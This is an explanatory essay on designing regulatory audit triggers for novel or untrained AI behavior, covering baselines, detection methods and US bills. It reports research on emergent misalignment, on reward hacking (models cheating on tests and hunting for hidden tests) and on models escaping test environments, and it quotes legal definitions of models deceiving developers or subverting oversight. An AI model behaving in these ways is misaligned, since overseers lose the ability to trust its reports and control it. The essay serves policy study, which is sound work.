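# Novel or Untrained AI Behavior as a Trigger for Regulatory Audit

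## Regulatory triggers, audits and baselines

A regulatory trigger is a condition in a rule that, when met, creates a duty, such as reporting an event, repeating a test or submitting to an audit. An audit is an examination of a model or system against a stated standard by someone other than the team that built it. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) need triggers because companies keep changing their models after an audit, and a full audit after every change would be unworkable.

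One proposal would require a new audit when a model shows novel behavior, meaning that it does something its developer had not trained it to do or that its behavior has moved a measurable distance from a baseline. The baseline is the fixed reference for judging whether behavior is new or changed. Much of the difficulty is that "novel" can mean untrained, unintended, unforeseen, unexpected or drifted, and a model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

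### Why an audit goes out of date

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an AI tool in hiring must have an outsider check it for bias, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. That makes sense if the tool stays roughly the same during that year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used simulated investment decisions to test whether language models that companies rent from a provider stay the same. The first test, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the route the test had used. The fourth kept its name but no longer behaved as it had in the first test. Facchini therefore treats an audit result as a claim about a model on the date it was tested, since the provider controls the model and can change it afterward.

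An audit finding may stay useful for much less than a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and users change their habits. It proposes that findings lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them fails, but concedes that AI auditors have not agreed on what should trigger re-certification. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, which is whether a difference is large or harmful enough to matter, not just detectable, but AI auditing has no agreed equivalent.

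### How developers make and serve a language model

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units influence one another, and they are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and filter a very large body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

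Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers can train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or score its answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely (reinforcement learning). The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They choose the examples and the scoring method, but the model's behavior depends on the learned weights, so there is no complete written list of what it has learned to do.

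People rarely use a bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A developer or business customer will usually add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They may also connect tools, such as a browser or a memory, which let the model take actions as well as write text. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Customers commonly access all of this over the internet, on the provider's machines, so the provider can change it without the customer doing anything. The provider cannot change a model in this way if the customer has downloaded its weights and runs them in-house.

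Almost everything in this arrangement can change after release. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, sorts the changes into four layers:

- the model, when a developer trains it further, for example on new data or new human feedback
- the system, when someone adds tools or data sources or rewrites the system prompt
- the safeguards, when someone replaces a filter or moves its cut-off
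- the organization, when human oversight or the responsibility for monitoring changes hands

Ordinary conversation with users doesn't change the weights of most language models. But a user can change the risk without changing the weights or code. In one of CERRE's examples, an HR department uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off in a tool that ranks job applicants.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three product changes and found the weights unaffected. By Anthropic's account, one change was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse in combination with other prompt changes. The company removed it after four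 days. Anthropic had at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the fault. A trigger that tracked only the weights would have missed all three changes. However, worse code from a programming assistant is mainly a quality problem, and a regulator might not want it to trigger an audit.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, consider how such changes affect users. After an update, the same input can produce a different output, and the user may have no way to find out why. They do not recommend that companies announce every change, since people would stop reading the notices. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and a trigger is one way to write that decision down in advance.

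### The five parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. A rule about changed behavior also needs a baseline, and it has to name the party that does the measuring. Suppose a city adopted this (invented) rule for hiring software:

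1. The baseline is the tool's recommendation on each of 1,000 stored applications on the day of approval.
2. The measure is the share of those applications on which the tool now recommends something different.
3. The threshold is 5 percent.
4. The vendor makes the comparison every month.
5. If the share exceeds the threshold, the vendor must commission a new audit.

Changing a single line can change how the whole rule works. A threshold of half a percent might trigger an audit when nothing had changed, because many language models vary their answers from one run to the next. If an outside laboratory made the comparison, the vendor could not quietly repeat it until it got a good result. A sensitive threshold would be more acceptable if crossing it had a milder consequence, such as a notice to the regulator. The rule also cannot detect a change in how the tool treats applicants who are nothing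 like those in the stored baseline.

### Types of trigger

Existing and proposed rules use six main kinds of condition.

- A calendar trigger trips when a set period has passed since the last examination, as under New York City's hiring law.
- A size trigger trips when the computing power that went into training a model exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations.
- A capability trigger trips when a model reaches a set level of performance at some task, such as finding security holes in software.
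- A change trigger trips when someone alters the model, the system or its purpose in a way the rule specifies.
- A harm trigger trips when damage has occurred, for example an injury or a financial loss.
- A behavior trigger trips when a model does something of a specified kind, such as breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI models did in July 2026, whether or not anyone altered the model and whether or not harm followed.

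Laws now usually decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. California's statute, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York adopted California's language in March 2026, and a bill in Illinois, SB 315, matches it. The European Union presumes that models trained with 10^25 operations or more pose a systemic risk, though a developer can rebut the presumption. The Center sees no strong technical basis for these thresholds.

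A regime can use several triggers at once. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the deployed system's behavior continuously and automatically. A trigger for novel behavior would apply mainly to this continuous monitoring.

### What a good trigger has to do

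California law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends updates to the definition of "frontier model", to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, ask that definitions be "risk-tracking, resilient to circumvention, clear, and flexible". Flexibility depends largely on who may revise the rule and how fast. Applied to triggers, the other criteria amount to five tests: a trigger should trip when something important has happened, seldom trip otherwise, be verifiable by outsiders, let companies know in advance what it requires, and be hard to manipulate.

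For any given measure, the first two tests conflict, because a lower threshold misses less but produces more false alarms, meaning cases where the trigger trips although nothing of regulatory concern has changed. Brundage and colleagues point out that people differ in whether they would rather tolerate an unnecessary audit or a dangerous system that escapes one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leans toward avoiding false alarms, at least for incident reports. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because reporting schemes in other fields have sometimes used criteria so broad that useful reports were lost among irrelevant ones.

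Outsiders need to be able to check whether a rule applies to a company, because otherwise the company decides for itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites New York's earlier experience, where leaving that decision to companies led to "widespread null compliance". Training compute is fairly easy to verify, since the data center's operator can in principle confirm the figure. Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test of a model's risks, but they may have no way to observe the size of its training data.

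Companies need to understand what a rule means. When a rule is unclear to them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, some do more than the law requires out of caution, others fall short by mistake and suffer for it, and the public gets weaker protection and more litigation. Companies also benefit from knowing early that a rule will apply to them. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results require a finished model, and effects on the public appear only after release. Triggers based on behavior come too late to impose duties on how a developer selects its training data, because training is over by the time the behavior appears.

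*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* addresses manipulation by citing Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The danger is greater when the measure is only indirectly related to the risk the law is meant to address. Compute, for example, is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Behavior seems more closely related to risk than compute is, which is much of its appeal as a trigger, but a developer has far more ways to influence a model's behavior in a test than to hide a year's use of a data center.

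### Novel compared with what?

In early December 2026, six American AI companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised a process for internal controls meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The quoted commitment does not specify whose expectations count or where they are recorded. An auditor would have to choose a baseline before applying the phrase, and there are at least five possible baselines.

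| Baseline | A behavior is novel if | Usual word |
|---|---|---|
| The training | the training data and training objectives did not contain it or aim at it | untrained |
| The developer's intention | it goes against what the developer or operator wanted or instructed, whether or not training produced it | unintended |
| The approval file | it lies outside what the documents behind the approval foresaw | unforeseen |
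| The list of known effects | the list does not include it | unexpected |
| The model's own earlier behavior | the deployed model or system behaved differently when someone recorded the baseline | drifted |

The baselines differ in who holds the record. Developers keep most information about training to themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what they do publish as limited and inconsistent. Some of their intentions may be in written instructions and others only in employees' minds. An approval file is a definite document, but the company has much influence over what it says. CERRE notes that European providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of their first conformity assessment, the check that EU law requires before sale, and so can influence which later changes count as unforeseen. General-purpose systems, which have no single intended use, generally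 lack such a file. A list of known effects, like those used in drug law, requires someone to collect reports and keep it current. The model's earlier behavior is the only baseline an outsider can record without the company's help, by storing the model's answers to fixed questions before its behavior changes.

Whether a behavior triggers an audit can depend on the baseline it is compared with. For example, a bank's customer service assistant might promise a customer a refund the bank never authorized. Its training data surely contained many promises of refunds, so the behavior is not untrained. It is unintended if the system prompt forbade such promises, and unforeseen if the approval file covered only questions about opening hours and account balances. It is not unexpected if the vendor's list of known faults already mentions invented refunds, and it is not drift if the assistant was making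 the same promises on the day of the audit.

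## What "behavior outside training" could mean

People who say that nobody trained a model to do what it just did are using its training as the baseline. A legislator who wanted to put that idea into a rule would have to choose among at least four readings:

- The output does not appear in the training data.
- The input is unlike the training data.
- No training objective aimed at the behavior.
- The behavior did not appear in tests before release.

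A rule based on outputs or inputs would trigger audits almost constantly. Rules based on objectives or tests might single out a few events worth a regulator's time, but they have their own problems.

### Output absent from the training data

On the most literal reading, a model behaves outside its training when it writes text that doesn't appear in its training data. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported some years ago that language models routinely write word sequences absent from their data, and simple counting suggests why. The training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and so at most 4.6 trillion different ten-token sequences. A vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens allows 10^30 such sequences. Most would be gibberish, but if one in a trillion made sense, the sensible sequences would still outnumber those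 in the training data by more than 200,000 to one.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds which of its passages appear word for word in the training data. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of average length (458 tokens) takes about four and a half seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

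Matches also tend to appear in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little copying in any language. Of the tokens that matched, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent were in its decision, which is presumably the part a regulator would care about. A literal rule would also count copied code as novel if its variables had been renamed. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables made OLMoTrace perform far worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

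A regulator might prefer to know which training examples caused a behavior. The direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changed, but nobody can do that for billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model by calculating how its weights and output would shift if one example had counted slightly less. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested whether these estimates point to the right examples. The study trained one model with all the sentences that had a certain grammatical feature or bore on a certain fact, and another without them, to confirm that the model had learned the feature from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked highly were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature. The largest training set in this test was about 800 times smaller than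 OLMo's.

A model may learn a behavior without seeing a specific example of it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who deleted every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training text. A model trained on the remaining text still handled such phrases, apparently because it had learned from related constructions. It is hard to say whether a law should call that behavior untrained, since the model learned it from data that contained no instance of it.

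Access to training data is a more practical obstacle. OLMoTrace can work with any language model, but only for someone who holds the model's full training data. The Allen Institute publishes its data, so anyone can trace an OLMo answer. Most commercial models are trained on proprietary data, so only the developer can trace their answers unless a law or contract gives an auditor access.

Even if every output could be traced perfectly to the training data, novelty would not be a good audit trigger, because it would flag an original limerick and miss nerve agent instructions recited from an old web page.

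### Input unlike the training data

A rule could instead depend on whether the model was working on unfamiliar material. Engineers often describe this as the difference between interpolation, where a new case lies among the known ones, and extrapolation, where it lies outside them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that nearly every new case counts as extrapolation under the standard geometric definition.

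The definition treats each input as a point whose coordinates are the numbers that describe it, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The convex hull of a training set is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around all its points. A new input counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull. If a few thousand training points are scattered over a flat disk, almost every new point on the disk falls inside their hull. But a point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the training points in even one direction, and a space with many dimensions has many more directions in which that can happen.

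Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the training set's hull approaches 1 if the set has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and 0 if it has fewer. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10^27 for 200. The images in CIFAR, a standard test collection of small color pictures, have 3,072 dimensions.

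Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures, because these are not spread evenly through a ball. In one test they represented each picture by some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from it. For ImageNet, a collection with a million training pictures, 90 percent of new pictures fell inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26 percent when they kept 20, and 1 percent when they kept 30. Networks still classify pictures outside the hull well, so being outside it is not a sign that a model is about to fail. A trigger based on the hull would trip on nearly every request, including those the model handles correctly.

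The hull is only one measure of likeness, and a strict one. Researchers also train detectors to recognize unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. This is difficult because the detector learns only from familiar examples but has to recognize unfamiliar ones of any kind. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends the group's 2022 work, proves that no learning method can guarantee a good detector in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, if a hiring tool learned from engineers' applications and some nurses' applications look exactly the same, the detector can't label both groups correctly.

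Some of their impossibility results hold even without overlap. For one common type of network, detection is then learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length do form a finite set, but it is so large that this is little reassurance. They also found conditions under which detection works, for instance when unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

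Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the theory's negative results become positive under a weaker standard that does not require one guarantee to hold uniformly across all cases. A regulator could probably use a detector for a narrow product, such as a chest X-ray reader that should reject pictures of knees. It is much less clear what would count as unfamiliar for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users ask about all kinds of topics.

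An unfamiliar input is not a behavior. A model can respond to a strange question in an ordinary way, so under this reading the user's question would trigger the audit even though the model did nothing unusual.

### Behavior that no training objective aimed at

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the accuracy of the model's next-word predictions or the score a grader gives its answers. A behavior that no objective was meant to produce is a side effect of training, and the best-known example is a serious one.

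In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. A model fine-tuned only on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned.

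The effect doesn't depend on copying bad answers. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The model received only scores, but it still became misaligned on unrelated questions.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They then gave each copy prompts on other subjects and collected 1,344 answers from it. An AI judge rated 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the answers, respectively, as misaligned but coherent. The medical run used only about 6,350 examples. A customer could train on that much data without coming near any computing threshold in current law.

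In other experiments, the effect was easy to weaken. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at 18 percent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that an apparently instant cure was largely an artifact of answer length. Their "safe" training answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. So emergent misalignment is real, but a rate from one experiment is a poor guide to what a commercial developer's mixture of data would produce.

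Researchers disagree about why narrow training changes unrelated behavior. Wang and colleagues favor an explanation based on personas, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, and training on bad advice may strengthen the malicious ones, which then affect its answers on other topics. They compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, before and after fine-tuning, and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behavior. These results are fairly strong evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

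Another explanation is that general misconduct is easier to learn than misconduct confined to one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to see whether training could settle on a narrower solution, but found none that was meaningfully better.

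Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation, at least the version in which a model's whole character changes. Before any fine-tuning, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the planned training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the center drew more malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was -0.73 (-1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), though this probably overstates the relationship because they picked each model's best-performing layer. Instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Fine-tuning on medical and on financial advice changed a model's activations in similar ways, while fine-tuning on insecure code changed them quite differently. This is consistent with Haseeb and Tahir's finding of shared components in their three models, since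 all three had learned from advice.

An audit trigger that covered any behavior the training did not aim to produce would catch emergent misalignment. But whoever applied it would have to decide what the training had aimed at, and the developer's purpose may differ from what the training rewarded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had built an automatic grader to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but the grader also scored answers higher when they mentioned such creatures, which OpenAI had not intended. Later models then learned from the outputs of earlier ones, which made the habit worse.

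#### Reward hacking as a trained fault

Goblins are harmless, but the same mechanism produces reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by following the rules of a task while defeating its purpose. In a common case, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests writes one that only outputs the answers those tests expect. If this earns a high score during training, the model becomes more likely to do it again.

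*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. It used eight kinds of task that allowed cheating, such as a sales job where the model could meet its quota by recording invalid sales. In every pair, the later model cheated more, by 32 to 170 percent. Cheating rose by an average of 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in training. Part of the rise may be due to greater skill, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

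*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on hard problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, searching the project's history and then its underlying storage, or looking through the computer for hidden tests. Gui calls this a shortcut that models learned in training environments that did leak answers. The experiment clearly shows the behavior, but its origin is an inference. The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence of where the behavior came from.

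Misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models cheated even though they disavowed cheating when asked about it. According to a table that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts at one task, both under the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat."

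A trigger limited to untrained behavior could therefore miss cheating, one of the most common serious faults in current models, because a developer could truthfully say that its training had rewarded the cheating. The over-flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 raises a similar problem. A rule about unintended behavior, like those in some American bills, would cover such faults because the developer did not want them, even though its training rewarded them.

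### Behavior that did not appear in pre-release tests

The last reading depends on how the model's behavior compares with the developer's test results, not with the model's training. This is much easier to verify because a developer can file its tests and results with a regulator before release, and an outsider can later check whether they include a reported behavior.

The test results depend on how the developer runs the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report published with the models in May 2025, describes an experiment in which two copies of Opus 4 talked to each other with no set task. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, they soon turned to philosophy and consciousness. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, mutual gratitude, Sanskrit and silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual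 bliss" attractor state, describes it as "unexpected", and says it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual material appeared. A tester who used only short conversations would have missed this behavior, and under this reading it would have counted as novel after release.

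The choice of test questions also matters. Rao and colleagues ran StrongReject, a standard test of whether a model will comply with harmful requests, on their emergently misaligned models and saw no strong sign of a problem. The models had become worse at answering harmless questions, but StrongReject includes only harmful ones. A developer who relied on it could release such a model with a clean test record. If users then received malicious answers, that behavior would be absent from the record and would rightly trigger an audit.

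This reading also needs a rule about frequency. If a behavior appears once in 100,000 test conversations and later in one of every 50 real ones, the developer could say it had seen the behavior before, even though it is now 2,000 times as common. A developer could also find a serious fault in testing, record it and release the model anyway. This would not trigger an audit, because the fault was not new, so someone would have to judge whether the recorded results were acceptable.

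### Trained or untrained, wanted or unwanted

Whether training produced a behavior and whether anybody wants it are separate questions. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Wanted, or at least harmless | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Writing working code on request | Reward hacking |
| Untrained | A proof of an open theorem; the "spiritual bliss" pattern | Emergent misalignment |

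A trigger for untrained behavior covers the bottom row. It would lead to audits of emergent misalignment, but also of new mathematics and conversations full of emoji, and it would miss reward hacking.

The theorem also shows that whether a behavior counts as trained depends on how it is described. When an AI system proves something that nobody had proved before, the proof can't have been in its training data. But developers train models on mathematics and reward correct solutions, so proving theorems is a trained activity. The same ambiguity arises in emergent misalignment, where a model trained to give harmful advice about cars also gives harmful advice about money, which it was not trained to do. Almost any behavior counts as trained if it is described broadly enough, and as untrained if it is described narrowly enough. A statute would have to specify how broadly to describe a behavior,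 which seems hard to do in advance for a model that people use for thousands of purposes.

The "spiritual bliss" pattern is also hard to classify as entirely harmless. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests in which Opus 4 had a specific task or role, some of them harmful. Switching to poetry might be welcome when the task is harmful, but it would be a problem for a company relying on the model for bookkeeping.

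### The argument for the trigger

The case for auditing untrained behavior usually runs like this:

1. If nobody trained a model to do something, nobody has tested it doing that.
2. If nobody has tested a behavior, it is risky.
3. Risky behavior should lead to an audit.
4. Therefore untrained behavior should lead to an audit.

Behavior that a developer did not train may still have been tested, since testing is largely meant to find things that nobody trained. Anthropic did not train Opus 4 to produce the "spiritual bliss" pattern, but it recorded the pattern in 200 conversations and published the results with the model. Wang and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment with 44 prompts chosen to elicit it. A developer can also train a behavior and never test it under the conditions in which customers will use the model.

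If nobody has tested a behavior, its risk is unknown and could well be low. Distance from the training data is not a reliable guide to that risk. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the prompts furthest from the harmful training data drew the fewest malicious answers. But an unknown risk deserves more attention when the model can do more damage. For example, a new way of using administrator passwords probably needs attention right away, while a new verbal habit in a chatbot can wait.

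Auditing risky behavior is reasonable if the risk is material and an audit is likely to reduce it. Often a cheaper measure should come first, such as running a few hundred tests of the behavior. It is still sensible that somebody should examine untested behavior that could cause serious harm, but this argument no longer depends on whether the behavior was outside training.

Defenders of the trigger have a better reply, which applies even if the behavior is harmless. No developer can test everything, so the case for releasing a model rests partly on predictions about how it will behave in untested situations. When the model does something its developer did not predict, that is also evidence about how reliable the other predictions are. An audit would then examine the developer's methods as well as the behavior itself.

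The strength of this evidence depends on how often competent developers are surprised in the same way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer who understands its model well has a 2 percent chance of a serious surprise in a given year, and one who understands it poorly has a 40 percent chance. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one serious surprise, consider it 20 times more likely that the developer understands its model poorly than well. If nearly every developer has surprises of that kind, such as a model mentioning goblins oddly often, the regulator learns very little.

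Developers already treat surprising behavior as informative to some extent. In September 2026, OpenAI began a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. But a company that decides afterward what was unexpected can always claim that it expected a particular behavior.

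The reply therefore works best if the developer writes down its predictions beforehand. Emergent misalignment surprised its discoverers, but Li and colleagues could later estimate, before any fine-tuning, which prompts would draw the worst answers. A regulator could therefore learn more about a developer from the same behavior in a new model today than it could have in 2025. For example, before allowing customers to fine-tune a model, a developer could predict in writing that training on one subject will raise the rate of malicious answers on other subjects by no more than half a percentage point. If the rate then rose to 27 percent, a regulator would have good reason to ask what else the developer had got wrong.

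## Behavior the developer did not intend: American bills and statutes

In their bills, American legislators compare what a model did with what a user requested, what a developer or operator (a business that runs a model for its own customers or staff) intended, or what the developer's controls allowed. They have mostly avoided asking whether training produced the behavior. Most of their definitions trigger a report to a government agency rather than an audit, but either duty depends on someone being able to tell whether the behavior occurred.

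### The user's request as the baseline

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

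Taken alone, those words would cover much of what an AI agent does. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't ask it to open each file it reads along the way. The words would also not cover a model that helps a user plan a cyberattack, because the user requested the help. A second condition narrowed the clause by requiring that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

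New York's legislature used the same clause in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

New York's wording, which requires evidence of a risk, is an improvement on California's, which requires an increase in risk. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to an outside computer and fails. The attempt may not have made a catastrophe more likely, and may even have made one less likely, because the developer now knows about the problem. But it is evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had thought, so New York's wording would cover it, while California's arguably would not.

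New York has since replaced the clause. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to changes, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's newer definition of an incident, which does not mention the user's request. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

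DWT quotes her as objecting to the bill as a whole. The clause disappeared with the rest of the old definition, so its removal does not show that anyone had examined it and found it unworkable. Still, "without adequate specificity" is a fair description of the clause.

New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed giving developers 15 days and requiring them to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final law gives them 72 hours and also covers incidents they reasonably believe have happened.

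### Deception of the developer

California's replacement for SB 1047 was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Three of them require harm:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
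- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.

The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

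The conditions leave only a few cases, all serious. They exclude a model that lies to a customer, because it has not deceived its developer, and a model that openly switches off a monitor, because it has not deceived anyone. A model that hides a small shortcut from its monitor has deceived the developer, but it is probably excluded too, because it has not made a catastrophe materially more likely. The baseline is also easier to check than an intention, because a developer's monitors and access permissions exist as software and leave records.

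Developers in California have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### The seven-part definition in S. 2938

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, takes a much broader approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

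1. It acts against its instructions or programming.
2. It departs from rules that its designers or operators set.
3. It changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization.
4. It goes beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended.
5. It pursues goals other than the ones they intended.
6. It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
7. It "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

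Only the seventh part mentions harm. A court might read "otherwise" to mean that the first six must also be harmful, but this is not explicit in the bill. The seventh is also the only part that resembles a novelty test, since unpredictable behavior is roughly behavior that nobody foresaw.

The word "programming" in the first part fits language models badly. Everything a model does follows from its learned weights, so if "programming" means those weights, a model can never act against it. Otherwise, the word adds nothing to "instructions".

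This breadth matters less than it might because S. 2938 contains no deadline for reporting incidents. The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause such incidents, and developers would have to take part before releasing a system. A long list of possible faults is reasonable for planning tests but would be much less suitable for a duty to report every occurrence.

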